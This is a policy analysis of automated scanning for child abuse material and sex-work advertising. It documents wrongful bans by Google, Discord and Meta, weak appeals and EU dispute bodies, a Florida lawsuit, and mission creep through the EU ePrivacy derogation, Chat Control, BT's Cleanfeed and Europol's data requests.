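The evidence about race and gender is more limited. Brown interviewed one Black participant and one transgender woman, and about two-thirds of the online survey group were white. The transgender woman said that her phone company had found her advertisement, and that an employee had shamed her for it and made transphobic comments. She and other participants also found some sex workers' organisations unwelcoming, so replacing the police with community groups would not be enough for them.

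The effect of poverty is less obvious. Only 19% of the street-based group reported more economic instability after April 2018, compared with 72.5% of the online group. Most of the street-based workers had never relied on websites, and police were already arresting people like them on the street. Among workers who did advertise online, losing a free site was worst for those with little money.

### What survivors and anti-trafficking groups want

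Families of girls whom traffickers had sold through Backpage campaigned for FOSTA-SESTA, which the Senate passed by 97 votes to 2. The families had good reason to want someone to search those advertisements. A survivor who answered the online survey described a man who found all her clients, made her appointments and controlled the money. It took her three years to escape. Software that links advertisements posted by the same manager might have drawn attention to him sooner.

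Outreach workers also fear missing people. One told Bhalerao and colleagues that hearing a woman ask "where were you?" drives them. Four people in Brown's study saw some benefit in the software, and one of them thought it could help police find more victims by doing hours of searching in minutes.

The full report of *Erased* provides some rare evidence of both false identifications and missed victims. In the online group, ten people said they had been trafficked, by their own definition, while 20 said that someone else had identified them as victims, so at least half of those 20 disagreed with the label. In the street-based group, eight said they had been trafficked but only five had been identified, so at least three victims went unrecognised.

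Self-description is an imperfect test of whether someone is a victim. Eight of the online respondents had entered the industry before they were 18, which makes them victims under US law however they describe it. A few had also presented themselves as victims to get services. People under another person's control may not recognise it, as some outreach workers argue, and one said that outreach clients had come to see this only after long conversations. But another insisted that selling sex is never a choice, and on that view nothing a sex worker said could show that the victim label was wrong.

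Survivors can be mistaken about indicators too. The survivors Lugo-Graulich and Meyer consulted were surprised that hidden faces and restrictions on where to meet did not predict trafficking. Independent sex workers explained that they state where they will meet clients to stay safe. A survivor knows how her trafficker advertised but may know little about how independent workers advertise.

The sex workers in that study proposed combining signs. They would look more closely at three or more women who travel together, move every three or four days, have no transport of their own and don't seem to know the usual circuit. Prices well below the local rate might add to the suspicion. These combinations were not statistically significant in the study's sample, and an investigator would need to know the local market to use them.

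The survivor in Brown's study who would never call the police again still suggested using detection software to find advertisements that recruit people into the industry by glamorising it. A wrong flag would then lead police to someone who was hiring rather than to a woman advertising her own services.

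## Case reports of people wrongly accused or banned

Sex workers who lose an account seldom learn what triggered the ban. But in a few cases where a company wrongly suspected someone of child abuse, journalists have seen the picture, the police report or the company's emails, and could trace the mistake from the software to the final appeal. These cases show how an error gets past each check and how much damage it can do, but not how often this happens, because the public hears only from people willing to discuss such an accusation with a reporter.

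### The fathers Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. He took them with his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (The New York Times, 2022), giving only the father's first name, Mark.

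The photographs were new, so Google couldn't have matched them to a catalogue of known material. A classifier flagged them, and Google's procedure was for an employee to confirm that such pictures met the federal definition of CSAM. Google then reported Mark to NCMEC. Nothing in the photographs showed that a nurse had asked for them. Hill saw them and thought the decision to flag them was understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals.

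Google later said its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness. According to TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images*, paediatricians train the reviewers to look for such signs, but Google does not consult medical experts in these cases. The training would have helped little with a child whose main symptom was swelling.

Within a week of Mark taking the photographs, San Francisco police had searched his Google account under a warrant covering his internet searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to tell Mark, but Google had shut down Mark's email and his phone number, which was on the company's own phone service. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived in December.

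A day after Mark's troubles began, Google flagged photographs that a Houston father, Cassio, had taken at his paediatrician's request. Police cleared him as soon as he showed them his messages with the doctor. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the timing could be a coincidence or a sign of a fault in Google's software or review process that month.

Neither man got his account back. Mark appealed again and included the police report, but Google refused. It said its search of his account had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. A support agent told Cassio he had broken the chat service's rules by sending the pictures to his wife. The police had asked why the fathers took the photographs, whereas Google seems to have judged mainly what they showed.

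Google has reason to be strict about the pictures themselves. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, told The New York Times that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That could justify deleting a photograph, but it hardly justifies denying a father his email and phone service after the police have cleared him.

*From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill later said one of the fathers had recovered some of his data from the copy Google gave the police. NCMEC said that its CyberTipline had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021. That count included Mark's and Cassio's sons, so using it to measure the benefits of scanning means counting two false positives as successes.

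### Google's new appeals process

Hill (2022) reported in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* that in late 2022 Google began letting people explain the context of a flagged picture when they appealed. Google also began telling them more about why it had suspended their accounts.

The case of Jennifer Watkins, an Australian medical worker, suggests that this was not enough. In September 2023 one of her seven-year-old twins filmed his bottom on a classmate's dare and uploaded the video to YouTube from a tablet that used her account. YouTube's software flagged it within minutes, and an employee confirmed the flag. Watkins lost her email, photographs and documents, and could no longer read messages about her work schedule. This time Google gave child exploitation as the reason, and Watkins explained in her appeals what her son had done, according to a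 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Support agents replied that the video broke the rules even if a child had made it without understanding.

Watkins and Google agreed about the facts, so a better explanation could not have helped her. She wanted to know why Google hadn't just sent a warning. Google now says it may respond to less serious violations with a warning or by restricting some services. A graduated penalty like this would have suited her case better than the earlier changes. Google also says that employees review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts, and that users can appeal twice.

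Google has also banned someone after a correct flag. Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used set of AI training images to his Google Drive without knowing it contained abuse material. His report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he could not get into his accounts for months.

### Discord's chessboards

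In July 2026, users of the chat service Discord complained that it had banned them for posting harmless pictures of grids. The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* (2026) gives chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories as examples.

Discord explained that its software compares uploads with "known harmful material" and can wrongly match pictures that merely look similar, as perceptual hashes sometimes do. An employee always reviews a flagged picture, and the software is supposed to block the user's other uploads in the meantime. A bug made it ban the user instead. *Discord bans then unbans around 8400 accounts*, by donn, quotes a Discord thread in which the company added that staff had reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place.

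By Discord's account, its human reviewers reached the right decision, but this protected nobody because the software didn't apply it. In Mark's case, by contrast, a person agreed with the software's mistake. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and apparently no reviewer did. A company that promises human review should also check that the reviewer's decision takes effect. Discord could have counted, each day, the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned. That count should always have been zero, so it would have revealed the bug in May.

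Instead, the problem lasted about two months. Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its announcement, and 200 more over the following weekend. Its technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said that grids accounted for about 200 of the bans and other benign images for about 8,000, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. Yet users complained publicly about the grids. Someone banned for a picture of a chessboard can post it to show the mistake, which Mark could never have done with his picture.

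The forum post that quotes Discord attributes the bans to a match with CSAM, but Discord has not said what kind of harmful material was involved. The company says it has restored every account, though users dispute this in a note they attached to its announcement.

The 8,400 accounts amount to about one in 24,000 of Discord's monthly users. Few other incidents have such a count. The count covers only people whom staff had cleared, so it would leave out anyone whose harmless picture a reviewer wrongly judged harmful.

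### Bans at Meta

Many more people have complained about Meta, which has explained much less. By August 2025, over 500 people had written to the BBC about bans from Instagram and Facebook, often for supposedly breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta normally gives users several warnings before it closes an account, but it can close one after a single violation of these rules.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* gives the most detail about a former teacher in London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025 for child sexual exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about this, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as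 well. He got his Facebook account back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published his story.

Meta also apologised to Madison Archer, an Australian beautician. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reporting by Australia's ABC News, Instagram closed the account she used for her business after she shared a video of herself and her daughter. She appealed minutes later, and Meta rejected the appeal.

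In another case, the flagged material may have been real. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a New York community group, over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that hackers had taken over her accounts. Rodney sent Meta identity documents without success. German prosecutors, by contrast, could drop their hijacked-account cases once they understood what had happened.

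Most other complaints are unverified. A children's intensive care nurse in California told a local television station that Instagram had wrongly accused her of child exploitation, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the first account ban considered by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board agreed with the ban because the user had threatened a journalist. It received more than 750 comments on the case, and many commenters said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything related to it. Some of them may be lying, since people whom Meta rightly banned would say the same.

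### What Meta has conceded

Meta admitted in June 2025 that a technical error had affected some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem with bans. It has acknowledged broader errors in removing posts. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. SmarterArticles quotes Meta as saying that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

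Meta now says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce. This is consistent with Kaplan's estimate. If Meta removed 1% of all posts and a tenth of those removals were mistakes, it would wrongly remove 0.1% of everything posted. Neither figure shows how many child exploitation bans are wrong.

The complaints don't show what share of bans were mistaken either. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Even if all 500 people who wrote to the BBC had been among them and innocent, they would be less than 0.1% of those removals. But most people banned by mistake probably never wrote to the BBC, so the true share could be many times higher.

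### Appeals that software may decide

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would make more of its moderation decisions, but that people would still play a central role in the most critical ones, such as appeals against account closures. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta did not answer when the German news site netzpolitik.org asked whether a person reviews every appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed a ban also judges the complaint.

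Users' experiences give some reason for suspicion. Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. Minutes after she appealed, she learned that Meta had closed her case. She then paid for a subscription that was supposed to include better support, but another chatbot closed her ticket. Meta never told her which rule her account had broken. She suspects that someone tried to hack it, but nobody has confirmed this. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, says that when he followed Meta's link to appeal, he got a message that the company was already reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any.

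A refusal within minutes makes it doubtful that anyone read the appeal, but it doesn't prove that no one did. Ryan's case suggests that a human reviewer might not have helped.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said the older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper had asked about. The comparison may be accurate, but without the staff's error rate, readers can't tell how many mistakes the new tools make. Roberts's figures also don't show how well the AI detects its own mistakes on appeal.

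People describe consequences ranging from lost income to fear of arrest. Ryan felt isolated and worried that the police would knock on his door. His fear was reasonable, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, and a banned user can't easily find out whether one of them is about him. Bans for other reasons can also do serious harm. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, says some festivals stopped answering its messages after Instagram removed its page.

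### Dispute bodies in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons for a ban, and lets users take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users. It had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, and just over 5,000 of these fell within its remit.

Meta supplied the disputed content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), so the centre could examine very few of them. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. This may not help the user much, because nobody has examined the evidence and the platform does not have to follow the decision.

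Across all platforms, the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and disagreed with about a third. That share can't be taken as the error rate for bans in general, because users chose which suspensions to dispute, and platforms may have been more willing to send the content when they were confident of their decision.

The centre also refuses disputes about CSAM and hacked accounts, so it could not have helped Ryan or Rodney even if they had lived in the EU. Excluding CSAM is understandable, because the centre could hardly ask a company to send it illegal pictures. But it could still ask whether an employee had looked at the picture and whether the company had told the user which rule the picture broke.

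The Oversight Board is no substitute because its rules do not let it hear users' appeals against account bans. It took its first case about a ban only because Meta referred the case. In that case, a journalist who had received death threats needed contacts inside Meta to get anyone to review them. Victims, like banned users, can find the ordinary complaints process useless.

### A lawsuit in Florida

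American courts can order compensation, but federal law protects companies that report suspected abuse material. In *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t*, Pfefferkorn (2025) found only two earlier lawsuits that had tested this protection, and both had failed.

The plaintiff in the newer case, Lawshe, kept legal adult pornography in Verizon's online storage. Software run by Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, matched two of his pictures to hashes from NCMEC. NCMEC had tagged one hash as "apparent" CSAM and the other as "unconfirmed", presumably because a reviewer could not tell whether the person was an adult. Synchronoss reported both. In the second report, it stated that it had viewed the entire picture and that the picture showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe alleged that nobody at the company had looked and that the people in both pictures were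 obviously adults. Police arrested him based on the second report, and he later got the charges dropped.

In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that the law protected the first report, but that Lawshe's lawsuit over the second could go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, and the judge then cancelled the ruling at their request. Lawshe may have received something in the settlement, but other users can't rely on the ruling as precedent.

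Pfefferkorn welcomed the cancellation. She accepts that false reports can ruin lives without consequences for the companies that make them. But she argues that courts can't examine millions of automated reports one by one, and that companies might stop searching for abuse material if users could easily sue them. She also doubts that human review would have saved Lawshe, and asks why the police arrested him if the people in his pictures were so obviously adults.

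Her argument is good against holding companies liable for every careless report, but weaker against the allegation that Synchronoss falsely claimed to have viewed a picture. The law already denies protection to a company that acts with actual malice, and the judge thought the allegation, if true, could meet that standard. Applying that exception would not force companies to review every match.

Other kinds of lawsuit are still possible. Dawson (2026) reports in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* that the artist Emma Shapiro began a case against Meta in July 2026 over the loss of her archive and audience.

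### Asking a journalist

Press attention has often worked faster than any formal remedy.

| Person | Before a journalist asked | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and Cassio | Google refused their appeals | Google stood by its decisions |
| A mother in Colorado | Google refused to reconsider | Google restored her account, four months after she lost it |
| Jennifer Watkins | Google repeatedly refused her appeals | Google restored her account a day later |
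| Madison Archer | Meta refused her appeal | Meta restored her account and apologised |
| "Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas | Meta had banned her for about two weeks | Meta restored her account about seven hours later |
| "Ryan" | Meta had restored his account | Meta banned him again |
| Athenia Rodney | Meta had not restored her accounts | Meta restored them |

A Colorado woman's case resembles that of Watkins. Her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes The New York Times as saying that Google did not tell her when it restored the account.

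The table probably makes press attention look more effective than it is, because journalists are more likely to write about a restored account than an unanswered email. A restoration also doesn't prove that the original flag was wrong, since a company may restore an account to avoid bad publicity. Google still maintained that the Watkins video broke its rules, and said only that nobody had uploaded it maliciously. But these reversals suggest that some users lost their accounts for weeks or months over cases that the company could have settled in a day.

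Most banned users can't get a reporter to call on their behalf. The New York Times asked Google how else someone could challenge a rejected appeal, and the company had no answer.

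## How monitoring built for safety expands

Most of the people in these cases were affected by systems used for their intended purpose. Critics of scanning also worry about mission creep, in which a system introduced to protect children later serves other purposes. They often treat it as inevitable, while supporters dismiss it as speculation.

Dividing mission creep into four kinds makes both claims easier to check. A monitoring system can take on new targets, as when a filter for child abuse material starts blocking pirated films. It can cover new people, such as users of a service that nobody scanned before. Police or companies can find new uses for the data it collects. Or the system can outlast its planned end date.

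Each kind of expansion can be traced through the document that set the original limit and a later law, court order or company record that went past it. A leaked request or a draft law is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone wanted the system to expand. Expansion is not always wrong, since a parliament may extend a law because it works.

### An exemption that outlived its end date

The best-documented expansion is in how long the monitoring lasts. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of private messages. In July 2021 the EU created a three-year exemption that let companies scan messages for child abuse while it negotiated a permanent law. That law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation (CSA Regulation), which opponents call "Chat Control", was not ready in time. In 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the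 Derogation from ePrivacy Directive*.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the ePrivacy derogation by two years. The Council, which represents the member governments, accepted the proposal unchanged, but members of the European Parliament insisted on amending its scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) reports that they rejected the extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228. A campaigner quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), a blog post with later updates, said that Parliament had first voted, by a majority of one, against automated assessment of unknown material.

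When the ePrivacy exemption lapsed on 3 April, the companies that kept scanning criticised the EU's "irresponsible failure", according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, considers this scanning illegal, though the companies cited other legal grounds. In July the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, writes that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a political manoeuvre to get it through.

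Not counting the gap, an exemption planned for three years will have run for more than six. The Commission openly gave the unfinished negotiations as its reason for extending it, and wrote in its 2025 proposal that the extension would no longer be needed if negotiators agreed on the permanent law in time. Parliament also showed that it could refuse an extension.

But the end date limited scanning less than it seemed to, because large companies kept scanning without the exemption and the EU restored it within four months. The restoration probably also weakened Parliament's bargaining position, because governments that want scanning to continue now lose little if the talks drag on. Most of these governments want the permanent law to include the exemption with no end date.

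### What companies may search for

The exemption's list of targets has not grown since 2021, when it already covered new material and grooming as well as known material. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the permanent law would have gone much further by letting authorities compel companies to search their users' messages, including encrypted ones.

Later drafts alternately restricted and restored compulsory scanning. In 2023 Parliament wanted each scanning order to be time-limited, used as a last resort and approved by a judicial authority. A draft from the Council of the EU (2025) ruled out any duty to scan in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner". Another draft that July restored compulsory scanning, but only for images and web addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. In November 2025 the governments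 dropped compulsory scanning and agreed to let companies choose whether to scan.

Governments and Parliament still disagree about what companies may look for. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 that sets out their positions.

| Position | Known material | New material | Grooming | Whose messages |
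|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | All users of a service that chooses to scan |
| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No | All users of a service that chooses to scan |
| Some governments | Yes | No | No | All users of a service that chooses to scan |
| Parliament | Yes | No | No | Specific users, with a judge's approval |

What a company scans for greatly affects how many innocent people it flags, since Yubo's moderators dismissed a far larger share of grooming flags than Google's reviewers did of hash matches. France and Hungary nonetheless call detecting grooming a red line. France describes giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament. Starting with an ambitious proposal can make a broad scanning law look like a compromise, although negotiators on any subject use this tactic.

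The Council's lawyers object to scanning private communications without suspicion, and Meister reports that they rejected a 2026 version because it still involved a general search. They had no such objection to voluntary scanning of public posts. This weakens Spain's argument from November, when its representative pointed out that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 child abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find those videos, most were probably public, and TikTok could remove them without searching anyone's private messages.

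*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks (trilogue) between Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended on 29 September without agreement on private chats. The next round is due on 8 December 2026, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), published on 2 December, called a deal there far from certain. One option combines voluntary scanning of everyone with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, objects that adding further measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will still apply until April 2028.

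Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists have signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law. Nearly 500 people signed a similar letter in 2025, including Bart Preneel, who tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on portraits. Such experts are well placed to judge whether scanning would weaken encryption or how often software makes mistakes, but less so to estimate how many children scanning protects.

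### From abuse images to pirated films

A British court case provides the best evidence of a safety system being used against a new target. In 2004 the internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a filter that blocked websites showing child abuse images. Richard Clayton, a security researcher who had studied the filter, explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that BT's network diverted traffic for certain internet addresses to a separate machine, which then blocked only the listed pages.

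BT expected that others might want to use Cleanfeed. According to *Newzbin2* (McIntyre, 2011), a BT director said the company would "simply cancel the project" if pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to choose BT as a defendant.

In July 2011, the High Court granted a request by six Hollywood studios to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. The judge noted that the order merely required BT to use a system that it "already employs for a different purpose". A film industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had Cleanfeed. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces the final order, which gave BT 14 days to act and let the studios notify it of further addresses for the same site.

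McIntyre argues that expansion was inevitable once Cleanfeed existed. Cleanfeed made BT's case harder, because BT could hardly claim that blocking was impractical or that it did not understand what the court wanted. But the studios sued under a section of copyright law that did not depend on the filter. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that the studios regarded the case as a test and planned to seek similar orders against other large providers. BT might have lost even without Cleanfeed, though the order would have cost it more to carry out.

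Courts later allowed similar orders against websites that infringed trade marks, and in 2018 the Supreme Court decided that brand owners should pay the cost of carrying them out. The Kluwer Trademark Blog reports that providers agreed to exclude the cost of the blocking systems themselves, because they already ran these to block child abuse images and offer parental controls. Open Rights Group's *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement* reports that by then the courts had also set the orders to expire after two years, so that someone would regularly check whether they were still valid.

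These orders blocked certain websites but didn't send anyone's name to the police, so the case is much better evidence about how blocking spreads to new targets than about growing surveillance of individuals.

Hash matching has been more stable. Companies have used PhotoDNA for over 15 years, and many services still use it only to detect child abuse material. The European Commission concluded from companies' reports that the tools they used under the exemption were designed solely to find, remove and report such material. But the technique has spread to other material. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos.

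Software that compares hashes can work with any list, so adding a target is technically easy. Control over the list has kept PhotoDNA on its original task in so many services. NCMEC's analysts decide what goes on their list, and a film studio cannot simply send them a hash to add. This protection depends on NCMEC and the companies continuing to refuse to add other targets, so outsiders need to know which lists a company uses.

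### Who gets scanned

Monitoring can also reach new people while its official target stays the same. This happened in two cases without a legislature voting for the change. After FOSTA-SESTA, websites removed advertisements by sex workers who were not trafficked. Amazon extended hash matching from customers' photographs to web data for AI training.

The most ambitious plans to scan more people have so far failed. Apple dropped its plan to scan customers' iPhones before launching the system, when nobody depended on it and no court could order Apple to use it for something else. BT's director had assumed that a company could just as easily withdraw a filter already in use.

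The EU's temporary exemption expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The Commission's original proposal for the permanent law included them, but in 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to leave them out. This is strong evidence against the claim that scanning laws only ever grow.

The exclusion may not last. Ireland, which is leading the negotiations for the governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. If it did, the law would reach many people whom neither the 2021 exemption nor its 2026 replacement was meant to cover. The association also wants the law to protect confidential communication between lawyers and clients, which software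 that scans everybody cannot reliably exclude.

Parliament's plan would scan only suspected users, but it could reach customers of more companies because authorities could compel a company to scan. Meister names the German hosting company Hetzner and the email provider Posteo as firms that such orders could affect. Their customers would be protected from indiscriminate searches but could no longer choose a provider that never scans.

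### What Europol wanted from the data

In July 2022, weeks after the Commission proposed the CSA Regulation, Catherine De Bolle, the director of the EU police agency Europol, met a senior Commission official. Using minutes of the meeting that they obtained, Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) report in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* that Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data from scanning and wanted to apply the technology to other crimes.

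Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* quotes the minutes: "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement." Europol also said it needed good data to train algorithms. Under the Commission's plan, a new EU centre would check companies' reports before police received them. Unfiltered access would presumably have given Europol innocent people's pictures and messages too.

The minutes record an unusually explicit request for both new targets and new uses. They are good evidence of what Europol wanted, but they don't show that it succeeded. The EU has not adopted the CSA Regulation, so the data Europol hoped to receive from compulsory scanning does not exist.

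Europol's conduct in another case suggests that it meant what it said. After police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, in 2020, Europol's main role was to pass the data between national forces. It also copied the data, which contained more than 60 million message exchanges, and planned to train seven machine learning models to reduce the number of messages its analysts had to read. When the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, inspected the project in September 2021, it found that Europol, while developing the models, had written almost no documentation for monitoring their training.

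Europol paused the work and never used those models in an investigation. In June 2022 EU legislators expanded its mandate, giving it the legal basis it had lacked for developing AI. EncroChat had nothing to do with child safety, and looking for criminals in its messages was close to the reason police had obtained them. But Europol had started using the data in a new way before it had clear authority to do so, and the law changed within a year.

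Europol works on more than 30 forms of serious crime, according to *Europol's Data Dominance*, so it will often see another use for data collected about one of them. Europol told Computer Weekly that supervisors tightly control its use of personal data and that human experts check what its AI tools produce. Outsiders have trouble verifying these claims. Europol refused to release all its exchanges with the Commission about the CSA Regulation, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the refusal was only partly resolved when the case closed in November 2025 (*The refusal by the European Union Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol)*, 2025).

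Britain's Child Benefit checks, which used airline records to decide whose payments to suspend, are a plainer example of reuse that took effect.

### The argument for scanning more

Supporters of wider scanning seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it usually goes like this:

1. Child sexual abuse does grave harm.
2. Missing a case therefore costs more than raising a false alarm.
3. Companies should therefore set low thresholds.
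4. Human reviewers will correct the resulting errors.

The Commission's 2025 report describes steps 3 and 4 as a choice companies can make. A provider may tune its software to miss as little as possible and rely on reviewers to filter out the extra false positives.

Nobody disputes that exploitation does grave harm. But companies also flag old memes and pictures that teenagers take of themselves, and not everything in the same legal category is as grave as the worst cases. Anyone who proposes a new target for monitoring should have to show separately how grave its harm is. In the Newzbin2 case the harm was financial, and the judge still thought the order justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

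Step 2 is right when catching a case would stop the abuse. More precisely, the harm of a miss is the harm that detection would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the abuse itself. Denmark's records suggested one identified child for every 100 reports, and Austria's one for every 3,000.

Suppose that identifying a child is worth 10,000 times as much as avoiding a false report. On the Danish figures, a correct report would justify about 100 false ones, and a company should report anything with more than a 1% chance of being abuse. On the Austrian figures, a correct report would justify only about three false ones, and the threshold would rise to 23%. These numbers are rough because the records are poor and the calculation ignores the benefit of removing images. They still suggest that two people who agree about how serious abuse is could reasonably choose very different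 thresholds.

A low threshold makes sense only while a false flag does little damage, and mission creep can increase the damage. If the police could keep every flag and use it to investigate other crimes or train software, each mistake would do more harm, and the original threshold would be too low. Anyone who allows a new use of the data should therefore recalculate the threshold. The exemption also requires companies to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", which is hard to reconcile with deliberately accepting more false positives.

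Reviewers correct many errors, but they also confirmed the flag on the San Francisco father's medical photographs. More generally, low thresholds create more work, which makes careful review harder. Europol used to process and forward NCMEC's reports by hand. Computer Weekly reports that the volume became too large, so in October 2023 Europol introduced EU Cares, software that downloads the reports, compares them with Europol's own records and sends them to national police. By January 2025 the software had delivered 780,000 referrals.

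Europol's assessment recognised that the software could wrongly identify someone as a distributor or owner of abuse material, but the data protection watchdog found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks. Europol then promised to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed" and to improve how it removes retracted referrals. Automation removed one human safeguard because there were too many reports, which is the opposite of what step 4 assumes, but national police can still check each case before acting.

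The argument for scanning also has no built-in limit. Some abuse will always fall outside what companies scan, and its victims suffer just as much. The case for searching for known images therefore applies equally to grooming, encrypted messages and photographs that never leave a phone. Any limit has to come from a judgement about privacy or from evidence that the next extension would help too few children to justify the harm it does.

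### Who has to prove what

EU law required the Commission to assess whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits for children justified the intrusion on everyone else. In November 2025 the Commission found the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" but still concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

The second statement is weak evidence because the Commission had little chance of finding such indications. Companies had not told it whether they were using the least intrusive methods available, or whether they had assessed the effect on privacy, as required. The records of errors, identified children and convictions were also too patchy to compare, as they had been at the Commission's first review in December 2023.

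The Commission also rejected any standard based on the number of children rescued. It is right that no fixed number of rescues could determine whether scanning is acceptable. But it proposed no other standard, so it is unclear what result would have led it to call the exemption disproportionate.

This matters because neither side can prove its case with the available data. Under EU law, whoever restricts a fundamental right normally has to justify the restriction. An expiry date also puts the burden on supporters, who have to make their case again before the law can continue. The Commission's conclusion in effect moves the burden to critics, who would have to show harm using records that only companies and police hold.

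Child protection groups reply that refusing to scan also harms children. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a deal. A coalition of children's rights groups has called for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that De Bolle expressed grave concern before the exemption lapsed in April.

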